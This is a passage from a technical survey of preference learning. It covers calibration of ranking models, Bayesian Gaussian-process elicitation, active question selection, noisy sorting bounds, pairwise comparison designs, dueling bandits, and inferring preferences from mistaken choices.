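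The only data set with human preferences contained 260 viewers' ratings of 15 films. Here Wang and colleagues set the tolerances by a formula based on the data's size and other characteristics, and bucket pivot beat Borda by 0.44 to 0.40 on a version of Kendall's tau that allows ties. With the best possible tolerance, Copeland also reached 0.44, whatever share of the labels was missing. But that tolerance treats every pair as a draw, so the method predicts that every viewer likes all 15 films equally. On this measure, the score for that prediction equals the share of pairs the viewer tied. None of the methods clearly beat it, which suggests they learned little from the viewers' features.

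### Calibration

A person who acts on a predicted probability needs it to be calibrated, which means that rankings with a predicted probability of 30 percent should occur 30 percent of the time. Thies and colleagues show that there are several ways to make this precise for rankings:

- Full-rank calibration: among all people for whom the model predicts the same probabilities for every possible ranking, each ranking occurs as often as predicted.
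- Rankwise calibration: among all people for whom the model gives one particular ranking the same probability, that ranking occurs as often as predicted.
- Sub-k calibration: the full-rank condition holds for the order of any k options. With k = 2, it concerns pairs.
- Top-k calibration: the full-rank condition holds for the first k places.

Full-rank calibration implies the other three. Rankwise calibration is weaker because errors can cancel out. Suppose a model assigns a 30 percent probability to the ranking rock, pop, classical for both younger and older listeners, but gives the two groups different probabilities for other rankings. If 20 percent of younger listeners and 40 percent of older listeners rank the genres that way, and the groups are equally large, the model's prediction matches the overall average even though it is wrong for each group.

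Correct probabilities for every pair do not guarantee correct probabilities for rankings either. In one of Thies and colleagues' examples, all six rankings of three options are equally common, but the model predicts something else:

| Ranking | True probability | Predicted probability |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| A, C, B | 1/6 | 1/12 |
| B, A, C | 1/6 | 1/12 |
| B, C, A | 1/6 | 1/12 |
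| C, A, B | 1/6 | 1/12 |
| C, B, A | 1/6 | 1/3 |

The model correctly predicts an even split on every pair. But it describes a population with two large opposing camps, whereas the real one has none. It also gives B a 1 in 6 chance of coming first, when the true chance is 1 in 3. The model works as well as the true distribution for finding the ranking with the best expected Spearman correlation or Kendall's tau, since both depend only on the pairwise probabilities, but it would badly mislead someone who wants to know how divided people are.

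Thies and colleagues then tested several methods on 602 viewers' rankings of 15 films and 170 people's rankings of six German political parties. They grouped the predictions by probability and measured the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies. Ranking by pairwise comparison had the best-calibrated probabilities for pairs, but the calibration became poor when they converted those probabilities into a Plackett–Luce model to get probabilities for rankings. The Plackett–Luce model they trained directly on rankings was also poorly calibrated. The Mallows model was consistently the worst across all their data sets.

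These comparisons were not entirely even. Only the pairwise classifiers had an extra step to correct their probabilities after training. The Mallows model used one central ranking and one φ for everybody, so its poor results are weak evidence about Mallows models fitted to similar people.

The measure also stops working for long lists. Fifteen films have about 1.3 trillion possible rankings, so almost every ranking has a tiny predicted probability, and the gaps are close to zero even for a bad model. Thies and colleagues recommend checking pairs first. If the average gap for pairs exceeds about 0.1, they consider the model clearly uncalibrated for longer rankings too.

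Thies and colleagues also examined reward models, learned functions that score an AI system's outputs and are usually fitted to human comparisons. The benchmark RewardBench 2 gives a reward model four responses to the same prompt, only one of which is correct. They converted each model's scores into Plackett–Luce probabilities that each response is the best, and compared these probabilities with how often the response was actually the best.

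Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate on the benchmark, but not always, so accuracy alone isn't enough to judge whether a model's probabilities are reliable. Calibration and accuracy were most closely linked for safety and for spotting off-topic responses, and least closely for mathematics and for following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest this is because safety and relevance are matters of degree, whereas one small slip can make a mathematical answer wrong, so confidence is a poorer guide to correctness. They did not test whether better-calibrated reward models produce better language models.

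## Learning one person's utility from a few uncertain answers, from 2005

Label ranking depends on data about many other people, but often the only evidence about someone's preferences is a few of their own answers, some of which may be wrong. Chu and Ghahramani proposed a method suited to this situation in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2005). It works best for object ranking, because it uses the features of the options to infer how the person would judge options they have never compared.

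The method is Bayesian, so it assigns probabilities to utility functions. The analyst starts with a prior, which is the probability of each utility function before the person has answered anything. A noise model gives the probability of each answer under each utility function, allowing for errors. Multiplying the prior by the probability of the actual answers, and rescaling so that the total is 1, gives the posterior. The posterior keeps every plausible utility function, whereas maximum likelihood would select only the one that makes the answers most probable. This matters because very different utility functions can fit the same few answers.

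### When one wrong answer excludes the truth

A simpler approach treats each answer as a strict constraint. If a renter says they prefer house A to house B, the analyst discards every utility function that ranks B higher. This narrows the possibilities quickly, but Escamocher, Pourkhajouei and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Preference Elicitation under Noisy Preference Models*, point out that a single mistaken answer can permanently rule out the renter's true preferences. If the renter contradicts an earlier answer, no utility function remains.

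Escamocher and colleagues simulated people who were looking for the best of 1,000 options and answered 10 percent of questions wrongly. Each person's utility was a weighted average of three to six criteria, with unknown weights. The table compares a strict method, which chooses questions to limit the worst possible loss, with a Bayesian one.

| Criteria | Strict: questions asked | Strict: found the best option | Bayesian: questions asked | Bayesian: found the best option |
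|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.6 | 60% | 12.1 | 97% |
| 4 | 7.8 | 34% | 17.9 | 99% |
| 5 | 11.9 | 34% | 26.5 | 97% |
| 6 | 16.7 | 28% | 35.9 | 100% |

The strict method stops early because it treats every answer as certain. At this error rate, a person answers 5 questions without an error 59 percent of the time, and 17 questions without an error only 17 percent of the time.

The Bayesian method took between 2.6 and 5.5 seconds per question, which is slow for a live conversation, so Escamocher and colleagues propose a faster alternative. They draw 4,000 random sets of weights, count how many answers each set contradicts, and keep those within two contradictions of the minimum. They stop asking questions when the same option is best under all the remaining sets. This method was about as accurate as the Bayesian one and needed a similar number of questions, but took only 0.04 seconds for each.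 It needs no prior, but it does not give the probability that its recommendation is right.

### A prior that links similar options

Chu and Ghahramani's prior is a Gaussian process. Under it, the utilities of any set of options follow a joint normal distribution, and options with similar features have strongly correlated utilities. A common choice for the correlation between two options is

exp(−d² / 2ℓ²)

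where d is the distance between their features and ℓ, the length scale, determines how quickly the correlation fades.

Benavoli and Azzimonti illustrate this with an imaginary woman, Alice, who compares home temperatures. They set ℓ to 1.5 °C, so the utilities of temperatures one degree apart have a correlation of 0.80. The correlation is 0.41 at two degrees and almost zero at five. Alice's true utility has three peaks, because she likes different temperatures for exercising, working and relaxing. A Gaussian process can represent this, unlike a weighted average of features. After 19 comparisons, none of which involved 18 °C, it was unclear from the posterior whether she preferred 20 °C or 18 °C. After 40 comparisons, the posterior probability that she preferred 20 °C was close to 1, although she had still never compared the two.

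For the noise, Chu and Ghahramani use Thurstone's Case V, which gives

P(A over B) = Φ((u(A) − u(B)) / (√2 σ))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each utility, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

The posterior has no convenient formula because each answer multiplies the bell-shaped prior by an S-shaped curve, and the result is lopsided. Chu and Ghahramani use the Laplace approximation, which finds the most probable utilities and replaces the posterior with a normal distribution that has the same peak and the same curvature there. The peak is easy to find because there is only one. Benavoli and Azzimonti instead draw random samples from the exact posterior, which is more accurate.

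Chu and Ghahramani compared their method with constraint classification, a label-ranking method adapted to objects, on five data sets. Their method made significantly fewer errors on three of them. For example, it mispredicted 12.1 percent of pairs of computer processors, while constraint classification mispredicted 15.3 percent. However, the researchers had derived the "preferences" from numerical measurements such as processor speed, so the tests provide little evidence of how well the method handles human inconsistency.

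### Two options, one answer

Suppose someone compares options A and B, and let D be A's utility minus B's. D has a standard normal prior, and each answer depends on D plus fresh standard normal noise e. The person chooses A if D + e is positive, which has probability 1/2 before any answers.

The person will choose A twice in a row if D is greater than both −e₁ and −e₂. These three numbers are independent draws from the same distribution, so each has a 1/3 chance of being the largest. The chance that the person chooses A the first time is 1/2, so once they have chosen A, the chance that they will choose it again is 1/3 divided by 1/2, or 2/3.

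By the same reasoning, if the person has answered A a times and B b times, the chance that the next answer is A is (a + 1)/(a + b + 2).

| Answers so far | Chance that the next answer is A | Chance that A has the higher utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| A | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| A, A | 3/4 | 7/8 |
| A, A, B | 3/5 | 11/16 |

A strict method would raise both chances to 1 after the first answer, and the B in the last row would then be impossible.

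The Laplace approximation introduces only a small error in this example. After one answer for A, the approximate distribution of D is normal with a mean of 0.51 and a variance of 0.66. With noise of variance 1, the chance of another A is then Φ(0.51/√1.66), or 65 percent, compared with the correct 67 percent.

The assumption of fresh noise matters more. If Mara has a cold that makes tea attractive all morning, her second answer will match her first, so asking again reveals nothing new about her usual taste. Benavoli and Azzimonti simulated 80 comparisons in which each temperature had one fixed disturbance, as if from a draught in the house. A model that assumed fresh noise treated the disturbances as part of Alice's taste, and its estimates of that taste had far too little uncertainty. The snack experiment that Zylberberg and colleagues reanalysed suggests that real disturbances also persist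 to some extent.

### Choosing the next question

An analyst with time for only a few questions should choose them carefully. Chu and Ghahramani suggested asking the question expected to reduce uncertainty about the utilities the most. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, found an efficient way to calculate this expected reduction. It equals the uncertainty about the next answer minus the average uncertainty about that answer that would remain if the utilities were known. The remaining uncertainty is due to noise, which asking the question doesn't reduce.

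A fair coin toss has 1 bit of uncertainty. The first answer in the example above is also an even bet, so it has 1 bit too. Knowing D would reduce this to 0.72 bits on average, so the answer provides 0.28 bits of information about D. If the analyst already knew that A and B were exactly tied, the answer would still be an even bet but would provide no information. After one answer for A, repeating the question provides 0.20 bits, so asking about a new pair would be better. The best questions are those for which the plausible utility functions give strong but conflicting predictions. Choosing the question with the least predictable answer can instead lead to endless questions about near-ties.

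Calculating the gain for every possible pair can be slow. In *Active embedding search via noisy paired comparisons*, Canal, Massimino and colleagues represent the person and the options as points in a space, where the person prefers nearby options. Their shortcut is to look for a pair that splits the person's plausible positions through the middle, in the direction where those positions are most spread out. Over 40 simulated questions about food, the shortcut performed about as well as the full calculation and clearly better than random questions, even when the simulated noise differed in shape from the noise the method assumed.

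Information gain treats all knowledge about the utilities as equally valuable. Someone who only wants to find the best option can use expected improvement instead. This is the average amount by which a challenger would beat the current favourite, counting a loss as zero. Suppose there are three challengers:

| Challenger | Expected utility minus the favourite's | Standard deviation | Expected improvement |
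|---|---|---|---|
| X | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Y | −0.2 | 1.0 | 0.31 |
| Z | −3.0 | 1.5 | 0.01 |

Y is the one to ask about, because X is almost as good as the favourite but has little chance of being much better, and Z, though the most uncertain, is almost certainly worse.

*A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) reports an experiment on how many questions this saves. Five people tried to find a target image among pictures of 38 materials by repeatedly clicking on whichever of two pictures looked more like it. One picture was always the current favourite. When the program chose the other at random, people needed 18.4 clicks on average over 50 trials. Choosing the picture with the most uncertain value reduced the average only to 17.9, while choosing by expected improvement reduced it to 8.6. The latter saving is too large to be due to chance, but the participants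 could see the target throughout, and someone still working out what they like might answer less consistently.

Calvo Pascual and Mazurek (2026), in *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support*, also compare the current favourite with its closest rivals, but they ask people how many times better one option is than the other. In simulations with 15 options and moderate noise, their method found the best option 68 percent of the time after 30 of the 105 possible comparisons. The success rate was 61 percent when questions were chosen to make all 15 scores accurate instead, and 76 percent when all 105 comparisons were used.

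They also tested a rule for when to stop. After some initial questions, the program stops once there is at most a 10 percent chance that the favourite is more than 5 percent worse than the best option, or when it reaches a limit of two further questions per option. On average, this cut the number of further questions by 11 to 36 percent, and by the least when answers were noisiest. When the program stopped before the limit, the favourite was more than 5 percent worse than the best option in at most 9.5 percent of cases. But this depended on a cautious prior for the noise. With a more optimistic prior, the figure rose to about 17 percent in the noisiest simulations.

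### Differences too small to notice

People sometimes cannot tell which of two options they prefer. In 1956, Luce proposed that a person states a preference only when the utility difference exceeds a threshold, called the just noticeable difference. Smaller differences can still add up to a noticeable one, as with the 1,000 cups of coffee.

Benavoli and Azzimonti add this threshold to the Gaussian process model, so that the answer "I can't tell" implies that the two utilities lie within one threshold of each other. In their simulation, Alice could not tell 19 °C from 15 °C or from 21 °C, although 19 °C had slightly higher utility than either. When they simulated her again with noisy forced choices, she made two errors in 19 answers, both on the pairs she had been unable to tell apart.

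### Conflicting utilities

Alice might also hesitate because 20 °C is better for relaxing and 16 °C is better for exercise. If she weighs these considerations and adds them up, a single utility function is enough. Otherwise, Benavoli and Azzimonti give her several utility functions and assume that she prefers one option only if it seems better on all of them. The probability that she prefers an option is then the product of the probabilities that it seems better on each function. Suppose there are two functions, and 20 °C is ahead by one unit of noise on the first and behind by one unit on the second. The probability that she prefers 20 °C is 0.84 × 0.16, or 13 percent. The probability is the same for 16 °C, which leaves a 73 percent chance that she reports a conflict.

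Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, argue that forcing people to choose between options they cannot compare makes them look irrational, because they may pick at random and later reverse their choice. People who compare answers from language models usually have to choose this way. Benavoli and colleagues also study a game in which a robot learns a person's utility and decides whether to defer to them. They prove that when the person makes mistakes, the robot will stay under the person's supervision only if it keeps track of its uncertainty about that utility.

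*Learning Inconsistent Preferences with Gaussian Processes* (Chau, Gonzalez and Sejdinovic, 2022) drops the assumption that utilities determine preferences. Its model directly learns a function of two options, like the one Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use, so it can represent circular preferences.

### Crowds of differing people

When several people answer, the analyst can fit a separate model to each, but this wastes what they have in common. Treating everyone as one person has the opposite fault, because it counts differences in taste as errors. Simpson and Gurevych (2019), in *Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning for Crowds*, combine a shared utility with personal deviations. Person j's utility for option a is

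t(a) + Σ v(a) w(j)

where t is the consensus and the sum runs over a few patterns of taste. For each pattern, v(a) is the option's score and w(j) is how far the person shares the taste. Suppose a novel has a consensus utility of 0.5 and scores 1 on a science fiction pattern. Its utility is 1.5 for a fan with a weight of 1 and −0.5 for someone with a weight of −1.

The consensus helps predict the preferences of people who have answered few questions. Conversely, if only science fiction fans have compared a novel, the model can allow for their taste when it estimates the consensus. Simpson and Gurevych tested this on a large crowd's judgments of which arguments were more convincing, and found that modelling personal preferences improved predictions of the consensus, and vice versa. Fukuda and Inoue (2026), in *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences*,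 also apply information gain to crowds, choosing each question based on earlier respondents' answers.

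## How many noisy comparisons are needed, from 2008

Well-chosen questions save answers, but noise limits how much anyone can learn from a given number of them. The simplest case is a single pair. Suppose someone chooses A over B 60 percent of the time, and an analyst wants to find out which option wins more often. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits the chance that the observed share is misleading. If the true share is 50 percent plus a margin γ, the chance that n independent answers give a share at least γ too high or too low is at most

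2 exp(−2nγ²)

With γ = 0.1, this limit falls to 5 percent at about 184 answers, which is more than the analyst needs. The analyst picks the wrong option only if the observed share is too low, and by direct calculation, about 65 answers keep that risk to 5 percent. But the inequality gives a simple formula for how the number of answers depends on the margin.

| True share for A | Answers needed by Hoeffding's inequality |
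|---|---|
| 90% | 12 |
| 70% | 46 |
| 60% | 184 |
| 55% | 738 |
| 51% | 18,444 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of answers needed, because A's expected lead grows in proportion to n, while chance variation grows with the square root of n. Greater certainty requires a much smaller increase. At 60 percent, reducing the risk from 5 percent to 0.1 percent takes about 380 answers instead of 184.

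### Sorting a whole list

Sorting a long list of m options takes about m log₂ m comparisons if every answer is correct. Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, found how much this number rises if each answer is wrong with probability p and the analyst may repeat questions. For long lists, it is multiplied by

1/I(p) + 1/((1 − 2p) log₂((1 − p)/p))

where I(p) = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the information in one answer, measured in bits. The factor is about 2.3 when 10 percent of answers are wrong and about 43 when 40 percent are. No method can do better. Even the larger factor is well below 184, because a good method doesn't have to settle each comparison before moving on. Later answers can expose an earlier mistake.

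Repeating a comparison isn't always possible or useful, though. Two football teams may meet only once in a season, and someone who has just chosen between two flats may give the same answer from memory if asked again. In *Noisy Sorting Without Resampling* (2007; conference version 2008), Braverman and Mossel considered an analyst who gets only one answer per pair. Each answer is correct with probability at least 1/2 + γ, and errors on different pairs are independent.

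An analyst with one noisy answer per pair cannot expect to recover the exact order of a long list. If all pairs have the same error rate, the only evidence about which of two neighbours comes first is the single answer comparing them. Braverman and Mossel look for the order that contradicts the fewest answers, the Kemeny ranking, and prove that it is probably close to the true order. The total number of places by which options are out of position grows only in proportion to m, the number of options, so the average option is off by a limited number of places however long the list. The largest displacement grows only as log m.

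The proof uses a one-sided version of the formula for a single pair. An order that differs from the true one on d pairs fits the answers at least as well only if at least half of the answers on those pairs are wrong. The chance of this is at most exp(−2dγ²), the same bound as for asking about one pair d times. If 60 percent of answers are correct, an order that swaps two neighbours fits better than the true order 40 percent of the time, but for an order that differs on 1,000 pairs the chance is at most about two in a billion. Beyond a certain total displacement, this chance falls faster than the number of possible orders rises.

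Their algorithm inserts the options one at a time. The best orders before and after an insertion are both close to the true order, so the algorithm only has to consider moving each option by at most roughly log m places. It divides the list into halves, quarters and so on, and works out the best order for every set of options that could belong in each piece. One version needs about m log m answers.

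The computing time is a power of m, with an exponent of about 270,000 at an error rate of 10 percent, according to a formula in *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults* (Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues, 2025). *Sorting from Noisy Information* (Braverman and Mossel, 2009) reduced the dependence on the error rate and extended the method to rankings from a Mallows model. *Minimax Rates and Efficient Algorithms for Noisy Sorting* (2017) then introduced an algorithm that takes little more than m² steps but is slightly less accurate.

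Geissmann and colleagues reduced the time to about m log m steps, the same as sorting without errors. Their algorithm inserts options in batches that double the length of the list, finds each option's approximate place by a noisy binary search, and then repairs the order locally. They also prove that no algorithm can improve on the growth rates of the total and largest displacements. Their guarantee requires an error rate below 1/4, or below 1/11 on every pair if the rate varies between pairs and could be zero on some of them. Human errors are more common on near-ties, so the 1/11 limit applies, and the error rates of many human choices exceed it.

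### Which pairs to compare

Noisy sorting estimates only the order of the options, while the Bradley–Terry model also estimates how far apart they are. The accuracy of the Bradley–Terry scores depends on which pairs the analyst chooses to compare. Suppose ten options have nearly equal scores and the analyst can make 450 comparisons. The table gives approximate standard errors for the difference between two options' scores.

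| Design | Comparisons | Neighbours or directly compared options | Options furthest apart in the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 10 on each of 45 pairs | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Star: one option against each of the others | 50 on each of 9 pairs | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Chain: each option against the next | 50 on each of 9 pairs | 0.28 | 0.85 |

In the chain, the analyst can compare the first option with the last only by adding nine estimated gaps, and their errors add up too. An error of 0.85 in the log-odds can make a 70–30 preference look like an even split.

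Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, worked out how the error grows with the number of options, m. They measured error as the sum of the squared errors in all the scores, in the worst case over possible true scores. With n comparisons, this error grows as m²/n if the analyst compares every pair equally often, and no design has a better growth rate. The star matches this rate. The error for the chain lies between m³/n and m⁴/n, and Shah and colleagues conjecture a formula that would put it at m³/n. Two groups joined by a single pair do as badly as the chain. This happens, for instance, if people compare drinks with drinks and snacks with snacks but only one drink with one snack.

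Comparing every pair of 100 options takes 4,950 comparisons before any repetition. Analysts can avoid this by comparing each option with a small, fixed number of others, as long as the pairs form a well-connected network. The error then grows at the same rate as it would if every pair were compared. These results assume a known limit on how far apart the scores can be. Without one, the worst-case error is infinite, because some options could win almost every comparison.

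Shah and colleagues also compared choices with numerical ratings and found that the error grows at the same rate for both, even though a rating seems to contain more information than a choice between two options. Which is better therefore depends on how noisy people's ratings and choices are. In *Learning from Comparisons and Choices* (2017), Negahban, Oh and colleagues studied people with different but related tastes and found that having each person rank k options effectively divides the required sample by k.

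### Scores from a random walk

*Rank Centrality* (Negahban, Oh and Shah, 2012) proposed a simple way to calculate Bradley–Terry scores. In the earlier example, A beat B in 10 of 15 comparisons, B beat C in 10 and A beat C in 12. The method follows an imaginary walker who stands on one option and at each step picks one of the other two at random. The walker moves there with a probability equal to the share of comparisons in which that option beat the current one, and otherwise stays put.

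The walker moves from A to B with probability 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, and from B to A with probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. These moves balance in the long run if the walker spends twice as much time on A as on B. The moves between all pairs balance if the walker spends 4/7 of the time on A, 2/7 on B and 1/7 on C. These shares are the method's scores, and they are proportional to the strengths of 4, 2 and 1 that maximum likelihood gave.

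With real data the scores are only approximately right, and Negahban and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error. The bound is smaller when the walker's position soon stops depending on where it started, which happens in a well-connected network but not in a long chain. If the analyst picks pairs at random, slightly more than m log m comparisons are enough for the error to approach zero as the number of options, m, grows. No method could reliably rank the options with many fewer, because some options would probably never appear in a comparison. But the theorem is a poor guide to actual sample sizes, because the number of comparisons it requires grows with the fifth power of the ratio between the highest and lowest strengths. A ratio of 10 multiplies that number by 100,000.

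In simulations with 400 options and a ratio of 10, the random walk was about as accurate as maximum likelihood, even with far fewer comparisons than the theorem requires. Scoring each option by its share of wins was less accurate. When the analyst compared only some of the pairs, repeating those comparisons never eliminated that method's error, because some options faced stronger opponents than others. *Spectral Method and Regularized MLE Are Both Optimal for Top-K Ranking* (2017) later proved that the random walk and a form of maximum likelihood are equally good, up to constant factors, for finding the best few options.

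The walk can misrank an option that has very few comparisons. Applied to the 2002 season of the NASCAR racing series, it ranked P. J. Jones and Scott Pruett first and second, although each had driven in only one race. Negahban and colleagues recommend adding imaginary wins and losses to make such scores less extreme.

### Giving up a single score

The Bradley–Terry model may be wrong even for someone with a clear order of preference. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a buyer comparing four cars that travel 20, 18, 12 and 6 kilometres per litre. Car 1 is also the most comfortable and car 4 the least. The buyer always chooses a car that travels at least 10 kilometres further per litre than the other, and otherwise tends to choose the more comfortable one. The buyer takes car 1 over car 2 in 6/8 of choices,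 car 3 over car 4 in 5/8, car 1 over car 3 in 7/8, and car 2 over car 4 every time.

No single score per car can produce these figures, whatever the shape of the noise. The first two figures imply that the gap between cars 1 and 2 is larger than the gap between cars 3 and 4. Adding the gap between cars 2 and 3 to both shows that the gap between cars 1 and 3 must be larger than the gap between cars 2 and 4. The buyer should then choose car 1 over car 3 more reliably than car 2 over car 4, but does the opposite.

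The buyer does satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. Under this condition, the options can be ordered so that if A ranks above B, A beats every third option at least as often as B does. Bradley–Terry, Thurstone's Case V and noisy sorting with a constant error rate all satisfy it. Shah and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which score models failed but this condition usually held.

Dropping the scores reduces accuracy surprisingly little if the analyst has one answer on every pair. Shah and colleagues show that the average squared error in the estimated choice probabilities falls at best roughly as 1/m, as it does under Bradley–Terry, apart from a logarithmic factor. But the method that achieves this searches through every possible order. A fast alternative keeps only the strongest patterns in the table of answers, and its error falls more slowly, as 1/√m. In 2015, they did not know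 whether any fast method could achieve the better rate in general.

The disadvantage is larger when the analyst observes only some pairs. Suppose A and B each beat H 60 percent of the time, and nobody has compared A with B. The Bradley–Terry model implies that A and B would each beat the other half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity allows A to beat B anywhere from 40 to 60 percent of the time, and no number of further comparisons with H would narrow this range. The star design, which compares every other option only with H, is one of the best under Bradley–Terry, but it can leave the order of most options undetermined under strong stochastic transitivity.

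Pananjady, Mao and colleagues (2017) prove in *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* that many common designs have this problem. They remedy it by randomly assigning the options to places in the design. The error then depends on how many comparisons each option appears in, and for many common designs it shrinks to zero as the list grows.

Weaker assumptions help much less. Shah and colleagues show that if the analyst assumes only weak stochastic transitivity, the worst-case error in the estimated choice probabilities is almost as large as with no assumption at all. Under that assumption, knowing that A usually beats B tells the analyst almost nothing about how often either beats C. *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (2025) drops transitivity and assumes that a few underlying patterns explain most of the table of choice probabilities.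 The paper proves error bounds under this assumption, which allows circular preferences.

### Choosing pairs as answers arrive

An analyst who sees each answer before asking the next question can stop asking about options whose position is already clear. *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help* (2016) does this with Borda counts. Its algorithm compares each option with randomly chosen opponents, which removes the advantage of facing weak ones, and stops once the option's win rate clearly separates it from the others. An option whose win rate is 20 percentage points from the nearest dividing line needs about a hundredth as many comparisons as one that is 2 points away. Assuming a Bradley–Terry model would hardly reduce the number of comparisons needed, as long as no choice is nearly certain.

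The Borda count is one way to define the best option, and research on dueling bandits has produced others. In this problem, which Yue and Joachims introduced in 2009, a program repeatedly offers a person two options and observes which one they choose. It tries either to find the best option overall or to avoid offering bad ones too often. The table applies four definitions to the choices of Tversky's student, whose choices among five gambles formed a cycle.

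| Type of winner | Definition | Result for Tversky's student |
|---|---|---|
| Condorcet | Beats every other option more than half the time | None |
| Copeland | Beats the largest number of other options | All five gambles, with two wins each |
| Borda | Has the highest average rate of winning | Gamble b, with 54% |
| Von Neumann | A lottery over options that wins at least half the time against any single option | a and d 32% each, b and c 12% each, e 11% |

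*Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2015) points out that adding copies of an option can change the Copeland and Borda winners. If Tversky had added an exact copy of gamble e, the Borda winner would have changed from b to d, because d usually beats e. Only c and d would have remained Copeland winners. The von Neumann lottery would still win at least half the time against every gamble.

The Condorcet and Borda winners can differ even without circles. In an example from *Sparse Dueling Bandits* (2015), option c beats every other option 51 percent of the time, while option b loses narrowly to c and beats all the rest every time. Option c is the Condorcet winner, but b is the Borda winner. With ten options, b wins 94 percent of its comparisons on average. Confirming a single 51 percent majority takes over 18,000 answers by Hoeffding's inequality, so the Borda winner is much easier to find here. A Borda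 winner also always exists, while a Condorcet winner may not. In the preference tables that *Copeland Dueling Bandits* (2015) examined, the Copeland and Borda winners overlapped only 51 percent of the time.

A program that makes recommendations while it learns also has to count the total loss from bad offers, called regret. An option that loses to the Condorcet winner by a margin Δ takes about 1/Δ² comparisons to rule out, but each comparison adds only about Δ to the regret, for a total of about 1/Δ. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (2026) proves that, after T rounds with a fixed Condorcet winner, regret is at most proportional to log T times the sum of 1/Δ over the other options. An earlier bound multiplied the number of options by 1/Δ for the closest rival. With ten options, one losing to the winner by 0.01 and eight by 0.2, the sum is 140, while the earlier formula gives 1,000.

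The same algorithm also limits regret when preferences change arbitrarily between rounds. Its regret then grows with the square root of the product of T and the number of options, which is much faster than log T.

### Given and chosen questions

In *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024) ask how many answers object ranking requires when utility is a weighted average of the options' features. They distinguish predicting further choices from estimating the weights, and questions someone else supplies from questions the analyst designs.

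When the learner can't choose the questions and the answers contain no errors, the number of answers needed to predict similar choices grows in proportion to the number of features. But the weights may remain unknown however many answers are collected. Suppose a renter cares about size and location, and every question pairs a house with one that is worse on both. The renter always picks the better house, whatever the weights, so the weights can't be inferred from the answers.

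Errors can help in estimating how much a renter values each feature of a house. Suppose the better of two houses leads by 0.8 on size and 0.2 on location, and w is the weight on size. Its utility lead is then 0.8w + 0.2(1 − w). If the renter follows a Bradley–Terry model and chooses that house 60 percent of the time, the lead must equal the log-odds, 0.405, which gives w = 0.34. The error rate shows how large the lead is, whereas an error-free choice shows only that it is positive. This works only if the noise has the assumed form and size.

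Errors make prediction harder when all the supplied questions are close calls, because the answers are then barely better than coin tosses. Ge and colleagues prove that no method can predict efficiently for every possible source of questions. They also show that efficient prediction is possible under Bradley–Terry and Thurstone noise if the questions are varied enough.

An analyst who designs the questions can avoid both problems. A renter who makes no errors will choose a house that is one unit better on size and one unit worse on location only if w exceeds 0.5. If the renter chooses it, the next question can test whether w exceeds 0.75 by offering a house that is one unit better on size and three units worse on location. Each answer halves the range of possible values, so ten answers narrow w to within about 0.001. With more features, the method repeats this search for each weight.

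When answers contain errors, the analyst asks each question many times and takes the majority answer. If the vote is nearly even, the feature's weight must be close to the value being tested, so the search for it can stop. Under Bradley–Terry noise, the required number of answers grows only polynomially with the number of features and the desired precision.

The bounds in Ge and colleagues' paper do not support their conclusion that designing the questions gives a large advantage even under Bradley–Terry noise. At a fine precision ε, the answers to the hardest questions split almost evenly, with a margin proportional to ε, so the number of repetitions needed grows as 1/ε². The number of answers needed by maximum likelihood with varied supplied questions grows at the same rate. They establish an advantage only for error-free answers and for supplied questions that are poorly varied.

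Designing questions also requires options with the right features, and there may be no house that offers exactly the trade-off the analyst wants to test. Some research on choosing questions still assumes that every answer is correct, including *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026).

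## Modelling a person's mistakes, and the limits of inference from behaviour, from 2015

Collecting more answers corrects for errors only if people choose what they prefer more often than not. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit and regrets smoking.

Suppose this person has 100 opportunities to smoke and takes 95 of them. A softmax choice model always assigns higher utility to the more frequent choice, so an analyst using it would conclude that this person prefers to smoke. The estimated log-odds of smoking are 2.94, with a standard error of 0.46, and more observations at the same rate would make the analyst more confident. The model would also predict the person's next choice well, so testing its predictions would not reveal the analyst's mistake.

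### Simulating the mistake

Evans and colleagues build mistakes into the model. They write a program that simulates how someone with given utilities, beliefs and biases would plan, and then infer which utilities, beliefs and biases could explain a person's actions. The mistakes they include are false beliefs, such as thinking that a closed restaurant is open, and changes of plan caused by impatience.

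Hyperbolic discounting models impatience by valuing a reward d days away at 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. With k = 1, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, so a person would rather have $100 now. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 today and $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23, so the same person plans to wait for the larger sum. On the 30th day, they change their mind and take the $100. A planner who foresees this change of mind is called sophisticated, and one who doesn't is called naive.

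One of their scenarios takes place in a small town with a vegetarian cafe and two branches of a donut shop. A woman sets off along the shortest route to the cafe, which passes the second branch, and stops there for a donut. The first branch was closer if she wanted a donut all along, but if she wanted to eat at the cafe, she should have kept walking.

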